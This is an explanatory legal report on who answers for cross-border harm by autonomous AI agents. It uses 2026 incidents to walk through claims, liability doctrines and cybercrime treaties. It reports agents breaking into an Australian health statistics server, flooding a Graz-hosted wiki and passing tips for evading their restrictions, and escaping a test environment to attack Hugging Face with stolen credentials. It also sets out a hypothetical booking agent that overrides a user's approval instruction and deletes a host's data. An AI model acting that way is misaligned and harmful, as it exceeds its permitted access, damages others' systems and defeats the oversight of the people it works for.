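# Resolving Cross-Border Disputes over Harm Caused by Autonomous AI Agents

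## Recent cases and the steps of a cross-border claim

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as browsing the web, running code or using accounts. When a company runs an agent in one country and it breaks into or floods a computer system in another, victims who want an explanation, repayment of their repair costs or a prosecution have to seek it across a border. Courts have dealt for decades with cross-border harm from factory smoke, oil tankers and human hackers. No state has set up a court or tribunal for harm done by AI agents, so these disputes go to whichever national courts, regulators, police forces and treaty procedures will take them. They became a practical concern in 2026, when agents run by OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, entered or overran systems in Australia, Austria and the United States.

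### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a research task about medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards of the public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. The agent then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, publishes figures. Accounts differ on the date because it was already early morning on 19 June in Canberra.

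OpenAI later told the agency that the model had then found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which it read back. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

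OpenAI was late in telling Australia about the incident. Its security team had a record of it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of test and training runs of its agents. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, Information Age reported. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

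OpenAI apologised on 29 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that the company conceded it should have told Australia in mid-August, and explained that it had wanted to investigate first and give a full account. Its agents had also breached two state bodies, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. OpenAI did not consider the episode at the Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to disclose, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the tabled documents, which describe a failed attempt to access non-public data, and it shows that OpenAI was deciding at that stage what counted as an incident.

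### DseWiki, Hugging Face and the notices

DseWiki is a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking software developers. In May and June 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents used it to pass one another answers to timed research tasks and tips for getting round their restrictions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, traced the site to a wiki host run by Helmut Leitner of Graz, Austria, who confirmed to the Austrian broadcaster ORF that it is his. Most reports, including Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, place the site in Germany. The operator's location matters to a claimant because it helps determine which courts are open and whose law applies.

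The published counts vary because people counted different things. The Nightingale Collective, the researchers who found the activity, counted about 18,000 posts across six wikis, four of them on Leitner's installation. Reuters gave more than 15,000 edits for DseWiki alone. The dataset that outsiders can check has 13,403 for that wiki.

The third case is the best known. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a US platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents; other accounts give five days. Both companies are American, so any dispute between them is largely domestic. The case matters here because it led OpenAI to review its earlier test and training runs, which is how it found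 the Australian breaches.

By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents (Ruberry, *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, 2026). Independent researchers had by then found traces of the DseWiki swarm on over 20 further sites, including the link shorteners of several universities (Cornelißen, *OpenAIs Agenten*, 2026). Wikipedia's operator found signs that OpenAI agents had edited Wikipedia pages and increased the site's traffic (WinFuture, *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle*, 2026).

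These incidents differ in ways that will matter in court. The agents on the wikis had OpenAI's permission to use the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers had escaped a closed test environment, as researchers told Fortune (2026). In the first case, a claimant can argue that the company gave its agents access to the internet and failed to monitor them. In the second, the complaint is that the company's containment failed. Sources also disagree about whether the conduct was hacking. Reuters, reviewing the wider set of sites, judged that it was not and that it was in some ways "closer to spam". An expert quoted in medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) saw attempted hacking in some of what the agents did to DseWiki. A prosecutor needs the conduct to count as attempted hacking, but a civil claimant might succeed even if it was closer to spam.

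### What governments and victims had done by December 2026

Australia had done the most of any government outside the United States. Albanese promised "legal consequences", though Hall noted in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that nobody could yet say what they would be. Albanese also announced that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, investigated the breach. The government also set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and is preparing AI legislation for 2027 that may oblige companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). No charge, civil suit or payment over the portal was publicly known by early December.

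According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late notice. Australia is not known to have made any formal claim against the United States.

The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki and was looking into it. Members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission to use its powers under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, rather than wait for companies to report on themselves. Since 4 September, Leitner has required anyone who wants to edit the wiki to get a password from him. It is not public whether he has asked OpenAI for anything.

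Lawsuits came from inside the United States. A US non-profit sued OpenAI in the autumn over who is liable when an agent gets out of control, according to *Wer haftet, wenn die KI ausbricht?* (2026). In November California's attorney general also sued, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The complaint mentions the foreign incidents and cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. It seeks an end to the alleged danger, a court order, civil penalties and other equitable remedies, but not damages for an agency in Canberra or a wiki host in Graz.

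### The harm so far

In Australia the agent entered a government system without permission, read non-public files and wrote one. Services Australia then had to investigate, repair and harden the system, with analysts working overnight. The costs are probably recoverable in principle, but no figure for them is public. Nothing so far points to exposed patient records, stolen credentials, deleted data or lasting access. For most of these, the public source is OpenAI's own review, which found "no evidence" of them, and a claimant would want to check that finding against the logs. California's complaint refers to foreign databases "storing sensitive health information", which suggests more sensitive data than the aggregate statistics the Australian government described. No court has ruled on California's allegations yet.

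DseWiki's loss is easier to see but harder to value in money. For weeks, a moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, at most about 100 a day, while some 400 new ones appeared daily. The agents replaced the front page nine times and created roughly 4,584 pages, against 2,640 that people had written since 2001. The wiki also lost the open editing it had always relied on. Nearly all of this harm is unpaid time and damage to a community, and a court asked to award money will want to know how much someone lost financially.

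### The steps of a claim

A claim over any of these incidents has to get through six steps, and it can fail at each of them.

The claimant must first identify the agent and the company running it. On DseWiki the clues were the speed of the edits and the account names, about half of which referred to OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to the company. That is good circumstantial evidence, but anyone can choose a user name like "OpenAIResearcher", and the company's confirmation settled the matter. Services Australia had no clues of its own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations but has not named them, and a victim that never learns of the compromise cannot begin a claim.

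The next step is attribution, which means legally treating an act as the act of a particular person, company or state. An agent cannot be sued or own money, so somebody else has to answer for it. That is usually the developer, which built the model, or the deployer, which put an agent based on that model to work. OpenAI was both in all three cases, which makes them simpler than most future disputes will be. Much depends on whether the law requires fault, meaning carelessness or intent by the defendant, or imposes strict liability, meaning liability for harm without proof of fault. Intent is hard to apply here, because the researchers who studied DseWiki thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI had wanted its agents to do what they did.

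The claimant must then prove what happened, that the agent caused it, and what it cost. In a civil case in Australia or the United States, the claimant must generally show that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The best evidence, the agent's own logs, is on the defendant's computers. Even Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the outside investigators OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face attack, worked on its premises for only six days in total (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Courts, regulators and police each have ways to compel disclosure. Police working across a border mainly use mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another's authorities to gather evidence for a criminal case.

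The fourth step is to find a forum, meaning a court, tribunal or other body with jurisdiction, which is legal power over both the case and the parties. Leitner could try a court in Austria, where the harm occurred, which would be close to home and work in his language. He could also try one in California, where the defendant, OpenAI, is located, and which can order the company to hand over documents and pay.

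The choice of law is separate from the choice of court. The applicable law is the legal system whose rules decide the case, and it need not be the court's own. A judge in San Francisco, for example, may have to apply Austrian law to a loss suffered in Austria. For most claims over wrongful harm, courts in the EU start from the law of the country where the damage occurred. That country is easy to identify after a car crash, but harder to identify when a website causes the harm, because the operator, the server and the readers may be in three different countries.

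The last step is to collect the money. A judgment has force only in the country whose court gave it until a court elsewhere accepts it (recognition) and uses its own powers to seize assets or order payment (enforcement). The winner of an Austrian judgment against OpenAI could collect only from the company's assets in Austria, unless courts elsewhere helped. For this reason, experienced litigators tend to ask where the defendant's assets are before they decide where to sue.

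### Two bodies of law and four kinds of dispute

Two bodies of law govern these steps. Private international law determines which country's courts may hear a dispute between people or companies in different countries, which law applies, and whether a foreign judgment will be recognized. Despite its name, it is mostly national law and varies by country, though treaties and EU regulations have made some of the rules more alike. Public international law covers the duties states owe one another under treaties and long-standing custom. A private person generally cannot sue under it unless a treaty allows this.

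In international law, the rules of state responsibility determine when a state has broken its obligations and what it then owes. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does, but it may be responsible for its own failure of due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to stop activity on its territory from harming other states. If Australia brought a claim against the United States over the portal, the argument would therefore be about what the US government knew and failed to do, with OpenAI's conduct as background.

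The disputes that can grow out of one incident fall into four kinds.

| Dispute | In the 2026 cases | Law that governs | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim against company | Leitner against OpenAI (no claim known) | Private international law, then the national law it points to | National courts, or arbitration if both sides agree |
| State against company | Australia's inquiry, California's suit, the European Commission's investigation | The state's own criminal, regulatory or consumer law | That state's courts and regulators |
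| State against state | Australia against the United States (no claim known) | Public international law | Negotiation, or a court or tribunal that both states accept |
| Company against state | An AI company contesting a fine or a ban (no example yet from these incidents) | The state's public law, or a treaty protecting investors | The state's courts, or an arbitral tribunal |

In the Australian case, the government could sue as a victim for the cost of repairing the system Services Australia operates, just as a private owner would, and it can also seek fines or a conviction as a regulator or prosecutor. Courts in many countries will help a foreign claimant collect damages but refuse to collect a foreign state's penalties, so a government that wants to recover its money abroad may do better to sue for damages.

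A developer may have a claim against a government that responds to an incident by banning a product or seizing a data centre. One route is investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor sues the host state before a tribunal under a treaty, contract or law. Leitner has no equivalent right against the United States. His government could take up his case as its own, through diplomatic protection, but it is free to decline and would normally expect him to try the American courts first.

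## Deciding which company answers for an agent

The first step of a claim is to identify the agent and its operator, which OpenAI's admissions largely settled in the 2026 cases. The law on who is responsible for an agent's actions is much less settled, and the question is harder when one company builds the model, another sells the agent and somebody else uses it.

### Tying an act to an agent and its operator

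The word "agent" usually refers to one running session of a model, with its own instructions, tools and record of the steps so far. A company can run thousands of sessions of the same model at once, and its customers can run thousands more. Evidence that a particular model was involved therefore points to the model's developer but does not show who was operating the agent.

The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One company ran them all, so a claimant would not need to work out which agent opened which file. Tracing each agent's actions would matter if the agents had belonged to several companies. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that agents from different organisations may pursue a shared goal by unlawful means such as price-fixing, and that courts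 will be slow to determine who is responsible, if they can do so at all.

Account names prove little, as on DseWiki, and an agent may also act through somebody else's account. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that OpenAI's AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. If an agent uses stolen credentials, the access log would show the legitimate user's name, and a victim who relied only on the log would accuse the wrong person.

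Technical standards for identifying agents are developing quickly. The Model Context Protocol governs how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol governs how they communicate with each other. Products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID give a company's agents an identity that its own systems can check. According to Blycha and colleagues, such tools can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties each AI system to at least one identified person or company, with software that checks an agent's legal authority each time it acts. Organisations would then admit only registered agents.

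A registry of this kind would help most with agents whose operators would cooperate anyway. It would probably have done little in 2026, because DseWiki let anyone edit and an agent that logs in with a stolen human account does not look like an agent. The proposal lists participants outside the framework among its limits.

### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Only a legal person, such as a human being, a company or a state, can be a party to a lawsuit, and no country in these disputes counts an AI system as one. Companies have still tried to shift blame to their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

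Legislatures could give AI agents legal personality, as they once did for companies. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has raised legal personality for some AI systems as a subject for discussion. The danger is that a company could hand its riskiest work to an agent with no assets and leave victims with only the agent to sue.

Three texts that appeared or took effect in 2026 focus instead on the person behind the system. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how English law treats unintended harm. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, grew out of discussions among more than 20 lawyers whom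 IMDA brought together. The third text is a statute, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as Assembly Bill 316.

| | UK legal statement | Singapore discussion paper | California section 1714.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 July 2026 | May 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Legal force | Not binding, but likely to influence judges | None, and it makes no specific policy recommendations | Binding law in civil cases |
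| Scope | Non-deliberate harm under English private law | Civil liability, mainly under Singapore law | Suits against those who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm |
| If the agent acted on its own | Developer or deployer very likely liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable | Existing law can often assign liability, but truly unforeseeable harm may fall on nobody | Defendant may not plead the AI's autonomy |
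| What remains open | How opaque systems affect proof | How to divide responsibility along the supply chain | Causation, foreseeability and the fault of others |

California's section bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts, a US law firm, describes the prohibition as narrow. The section creates no new liability, so a plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, and it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A company may therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That argument rests on much the same facts as the barred one, so the section's effect will depend largely on how firmly judges keep the two apart.

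### Negligence

Negligence is the main route for a victim who has no contract with the companies involved, such as Leitner, whose wiki OpenAI's agents overran. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable company would, and so caused a loss. The IMDA paper and a bill analysis for the California Legislature list much the same requirements for their legal systems.

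A duty of care can be hard to establish. Singapore courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the claimant and defendant were close enough (proximity), and whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. A company has no relationship with most of the websites its agents may visit, and the Singapore lawyers worried that a duty to all of them would be a duty to the whole world. Some of the lawyers answered that control creates proximity, because a company that decides where and how an agent operates ought to have the likely victims in mind. That argument fits DseWiki well, since OpenAI had given those agents access to the open web.

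The kind of loss also matters, because courts in England and California are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, where no person or property has been harmed. A case could therefore depend on whether corrupted data counts as damaged property, and a moderator may get no compensation for lost evenings.

Nobody has yet settled which safeguards for an agent are reasonable, so there is no fixed standard for breach. IMDA's group began with what each party controls. A developer controls the training data, the safety tests and the limits built into the model. A deployer controls the agent's permissions and tools, and decides when a human has to approve a step. A user controls the request and can watch what happens, though constant watching defeats the purpose of an agent. OpenAI ran its test agents itself, so it had nearly all of these controls.

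An agent's autonomy makes foreseeability the hardest requirement to apply. The Singapore paper separates the risk that some harm will happen, the type of harm, and the exact manner in which it occurs. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the risk and the type, but need not show that the manner was foreseeable. The old authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), where a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp exploded at an unattended manhole. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The paper's modern example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft but should have foreseen that trading could lose people money.

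Whether harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a judge describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" is nearly always foreseeable, but "breaking into a foreign government's server while researching medical spending" may not be. Some of the Singapore lawyers argued that since everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, unexpected behavior is itself foreseeable, and Blycha and colleagues take a similar view. The paper responds that foreseeability will remain a problem unless the claimant can name a defined type of harm.

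After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, a leading developer could hardly call a break-in by a test agent unforeseeable. But the agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, about a month before OpenAI made that attack public, so Australia would need earlier warnings to show that the break-in was foreseeable, such as the activity on DseWiki in May. The California Attorney General alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

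Causation is mostly a problem of proof. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and it is hard to say what an opaque system would have done under tighter controls. A model's chain of thought, the running text in which it sets out its reasoning as it works, may be unreliable evidence, because IMDA's paper cautions that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, where several companies were careless, English law sometimes allows a claimant to succeed by showing that each one materially contributed to the damage, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. The UK taskforce saw no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI.

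A defendant can also argue that the victim was careless. Under English law, such carelessness reduces damages but never eliminates them, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. OpenAI could argue, for example, that a portal letting strangers run commands without a password was poorly maintained.

### Vicarious liability, agency and intent

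An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, would help victims of AI agents because they would not have to find the careless decision inside the company. The UK taskforce rejected this approach; as Mishcon de Reya explains, vicarious liability passes on the liability of another legal person, and an AI has no liability to pass on.

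Employers can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. A few duties also cannot be delegated, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The hospital is therefore likely to be liable for harm an AI does to a patient, even if the decision to use the AI was reasonable. Companies rarely owe such a duty to the owner of a website that a stray agent damages.

The law of agency, under which one person can act for another, runs into the same difficulty. The Singapore group briefly considered it as a way to hold a deployer to what it had authorised, then concentrated on contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) thinks that courts can borrow more from agency rules. He suggests asking when the agent left its assigned job, much as courts distinguish an employee's small detour from a "frolic" on the employee's own account. For agents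 that drift this way, he pairs the analogy with strict product liability, which falls on the maker.

One of Yao's cases shows why the line is hard to draw. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, and he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised outreach, which arguably includes sponsorship.

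Claims that depend on a state of mind are harder still. Deceit, for example, requires that the developer or user intended the false statement or was reckless about its truth. A court can attribute the intention behind an agent's instructions to the company when the agent follows them, but when it departs from them, there may be no human intention to attribute.

The closest Singapore precedent is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a technical failure. The losing side argued that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. The majority considered what the seller's programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge, and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought of the price. The majority's test suits software that follows fixed rules,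 but the programmer of an AI agent may never have considered the action that caused the harm, so a victim who can choose between claims will usually do better to plead negligence.

### Defective products and nuisance

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the British statute on defective products is likely to apply mainly where AI is built into a physical product. Singapore's product rules cover narrow categories of goods and do not extend to losses from AI, according to IMDA. US courts are still deciding how far strict liability applies to software, and plaintiffs have pleaded it against Character Technologies, a maker of AI companions.

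The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers defective AI systems that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. The directive compensates individuals but not companies, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes. It is also a poor fit for the 2026 agents, because it covers products on the market and these were internal test versions that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

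The older English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) looks closer to such an accident. Water from a reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine, and the landowner was liable without fault because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. Some of the Singapore lawyers found the comparison with a runaway agent useful, but others did not want to class AI agents as dangerous things. The rule also developed in disputes over land, so a court would have to extend it to cover a company's servers.

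Public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. The government usually brings the claim. In California a private person can also sue, but only by showing a special injury. A foreign victim is unlikely to choose this claim first, but it has become one of the main theories in the most important lawsuit so far.

### California's case against OpenAI

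The state filed its complaint on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and commercial arms. The state is suing for public nuisance and under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires it to prove that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care, or to prove what the attack cost the platform.

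The California Attorney General treats the agents' acts as OpenAI's own. The complaint calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue systems as science fiction. It focuses on human decisions, alleging that OpenAI knew its models could break into networks and behave unpredictably, yet deliberately tested them without the safeguards used in its public products. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later from the victim. These allegations are meant to show that the attack was foreseeable, which defendants can still contest under section 1714.46.

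In its unfair competition claim, the state also says that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that its testing was under strict control. The company admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, Xinhua reported. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

The state wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the two would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person deceived, which could produce a far larger penalty.

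According to Boone, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a press statement that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

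In its legal defence, OpenAI could use the point about other labs to argue that it did no worse than a reasonable developer would have. But if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Whether existing law is enough

The UK taskforce thinks English law can largely deal with harm caused by AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its view that the lack of special AI legislation does not leave victims without remedies. Most of the Singapore group agreed that the common law can deal with many cases, though they expected claimants to face serious practical difficulties. Judges have applied existing law to new technology before, and claimants have long had difficulty proving fault.

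Neither the UK taskforce nor the Singapore group had much reason to conclude that the existing law fails, though that does not make their analysis wrong. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, describes the taskforce as an industry-led initiative whose job is to promote the use of English law for technology. The Singapore group included lawyers from OpenAI, Google and Meta, although its paper says that members did not speak for their institutions.

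Those who see gaps start with the difficulty of proof. Some of the Singapore lawyers thought it nearly impossible for an outsider to find the fault in a system that learned its behaviour from data. Yao accepts that courts can treat such failures as foreseeable in general. In his view, that establishes some duty of care but does not settle how to divide the blame between a user and a developer who each saw only part of what happened. He adds that unpredictable liability may encourage companies to move to friendlier countries, which would make cross-border claims harder.

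The sharpest disagreement is over developers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. The UK statement partly supports this. It says that makers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, and that the more general the model, the more extreme the circumstances must be before its developer is liable for someone else's misuse. But it also says that a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless they were unforeseeable. The best agents are both general and autonomous, so a court will have to choose which principle governs. If the deployer is a small firm with few assets, that choice may decide whether the victim is compensated.

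An agent can also cause harm even though everyone was careful, and under negligence the victim then bears the loss. The Singapore group considered strict liability as a solution, but its members disagreed about whether it suited AI agents.

Existing law looks strong enough to reach OpenAI over the 2026 incidents, because OpenAI built the models, ran them and chose the safeguards. The critics' argument is stronger when those roles are spread across several companies and countries.

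### One incident under two laws

Suppose a Californian developer licenses its model to a firm in Singapore, which sells a personal assistant built on it. A woman in Lyon tells the assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything sensitive. The document with her details is on a São Paulo server that is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the server to get the document and deletes part of the host's database, costing the host $200,000. This example adapts a hypothetical from the IMDA paper, in which the agent concluded in its chain of thought that it should ask the user, assumed she was asleep and carried on.

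Brazilian law might well apply, since the damage happened there. Under Singapore law, the host would sue in negligence. The host would have a weak case against the user, because the paper suggests judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and she had told the agent to ask for approval. The case against the Singapore firm is much stronger. The firm chose the agent's tools and permissions, and it could have enforced approval in the software instead of relying on an instruction the agent could override. The firm would reply that it had no relationship with a server host in Brazil, and that nobody expects a booking assistant to hack. The firm's terms of use make the user responsible for whatever the agent does, but they do not bind the host, who never agreed to them.

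To hold the developer liable, the host would need more specific evidence, such as safety tests that showed the model getting around blocked access, and proof that the developer then neither fixed the problem nor warned the firm. If the judge decided that both companies had taken reasonable care, the host would get nothing.

California's section 1714.46 would cover all three, because it applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Even the user in Lyon could not argue in her defense that the agent acted on its own, though she could still show that she had been careful. The companies would dispute foreseeability much as they would in Singapore, and they could also blame each other, or blame the host for weak security.

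If a jury put 60 per cent of the fault on the Singapore firm, 30 per cent on the developer and 10 per cent on the host, the host's award would fall to $180,000. For economic loss, California makes each defendant at fault liable for the whole award, so the host could collect all of it from the developer. The developer would then have to recover the firm's $120,000 share in Singapore.

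## Police cooperation under cybercrime treaties

A victim who knows which company is responsible for an agent still needs the agent's logs, which the company holds. Police can force a company to hand over records, but only inside their own country, so Australian officers cannot search an office in San Francisco. Countries have signed cybercrime treaties to overcome this limit. Members agree to criminalize the same acts, take jurisdiction over them, and help one another gather evidence and extradite suspects. Victims cannot bring claims under these treaties, but a police investigation may find evidence that they could not get themselves.

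### The Budapest Convention

The main treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but countries outside Europe can join the treaty. Parties include Australia, Austria and the United States. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

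Each member must write certain offences into its own law. Illegal access, which means intentionally getting into all or part of a computer system "without right", fits the Medicare portal case best. A state may narrow the offence, for example by requiring that the intruder got past security measures or meant to obtain data. Members must also criminalise altering data and seriously hindering a system. On DseWiki the agents altered data when they replaced the front page, and the large number of pages they added arguably hindered the site. But the wiki let anyone edit, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that the changes were made without right.

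Members do not have to punish attempted illegal access, though many do. The agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare could therefore be a crime in one member state and lawful in another.

Each member must take jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory. When someone in one country breaks into a server in another, both countries may claim the case, and the treaty requires them to consult, where appropriate, on which should prosecute.

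Under Article 12, a company must be liable if someone in a leading position commits one of the offences for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person lets someone else under the company's authority do so. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative.

The rest of the treaty is mostly about evidence. Because companies routinely delete logs, one member can ask another to have specified data preserved urgently. The requesting state must name the offence under investigation, summarise the facts, describe the data, explain why preservation is necessary and state that a formal request for the data will follow. The other state then has the data kept for at least 60 days, and for longer if the formal request arrives in time. At this stage it generally cannot require that the conduct be a crime in both countries (dual criminality). Preservation only prevents deletion and does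 not yet give the foreign police access to the data.

Every member also runs a contact point that is open 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Its staff can have data preserved, give technical and legal advice, and help find suspects.

To read the preserved data, police need mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure between governments. The requested state applies its own law and any assistance treaty it has with the requesting state. Without such a treaty, it may refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. If it requires dual criminality, the underlying conduct must be a crime in both countries, but they need not call it by the same name. The duty to help covers electronic evidence of any criminal offence, not only hacking.

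Under Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, police may receive data stored in another member state without that state's permission if a company or other person with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees.

### The Second Additional Protocol and the UN convention

Budapest members have negotiated faster procedures in a Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022. It would let police in one country directly ask a service provider in another for subscriber information, such as a customer's name and payment details (Council of Europe, *CyberSPEX*, 2026). In February 2026, Hungary became the third state to ratify the protocol. Costa Rica then became the fourth, leaving it one ratification short of the five it needs to enter into force (CADE, *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*).

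The protocol would add little in the Medicare case, because OpenAI was running its own agent and there was no customer to identify. It would help much more if an unknown customer had rented a model and sent it into the portal, because subscriber information might then be the only way to identify that customer.

Russia proposed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in 2017 as an alternative to the Budapest Convention. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed but only three had ratified, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The depositary record, the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. The convention takes effect 90 days after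 the fortieth ratification. Australia and Austria signed on the first day. The United States has not signed, so the convention would not oblige it to help with an investigation of OpenAI even if it were in force.

The treaty text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), defines illegal access almost exactly as the Budapest Convention does. Its rule on companies is broader, because states must make companies liable for "participation" in the offences without the Budapest conditions about leading staff and benefit to the company. States must also help one another as fully as their laws allow when the suspect is a company. Subject to domestic law, they must set up procedures through which victims can get compensation.

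Like the Budapest Convention, it lets states narrow the offence of illegal access. Azerbaijan has already done so and will prosecute only if the intruder broke security measures to obtain data or for some other dishonest or criminal purpose.

### Human rights objections to the UN convention

The most disputed part of the UN convention requires members to help collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Because each government sets its own sentences, a state that punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison could ask another state for a critic's emails as evidence of a serious crime.

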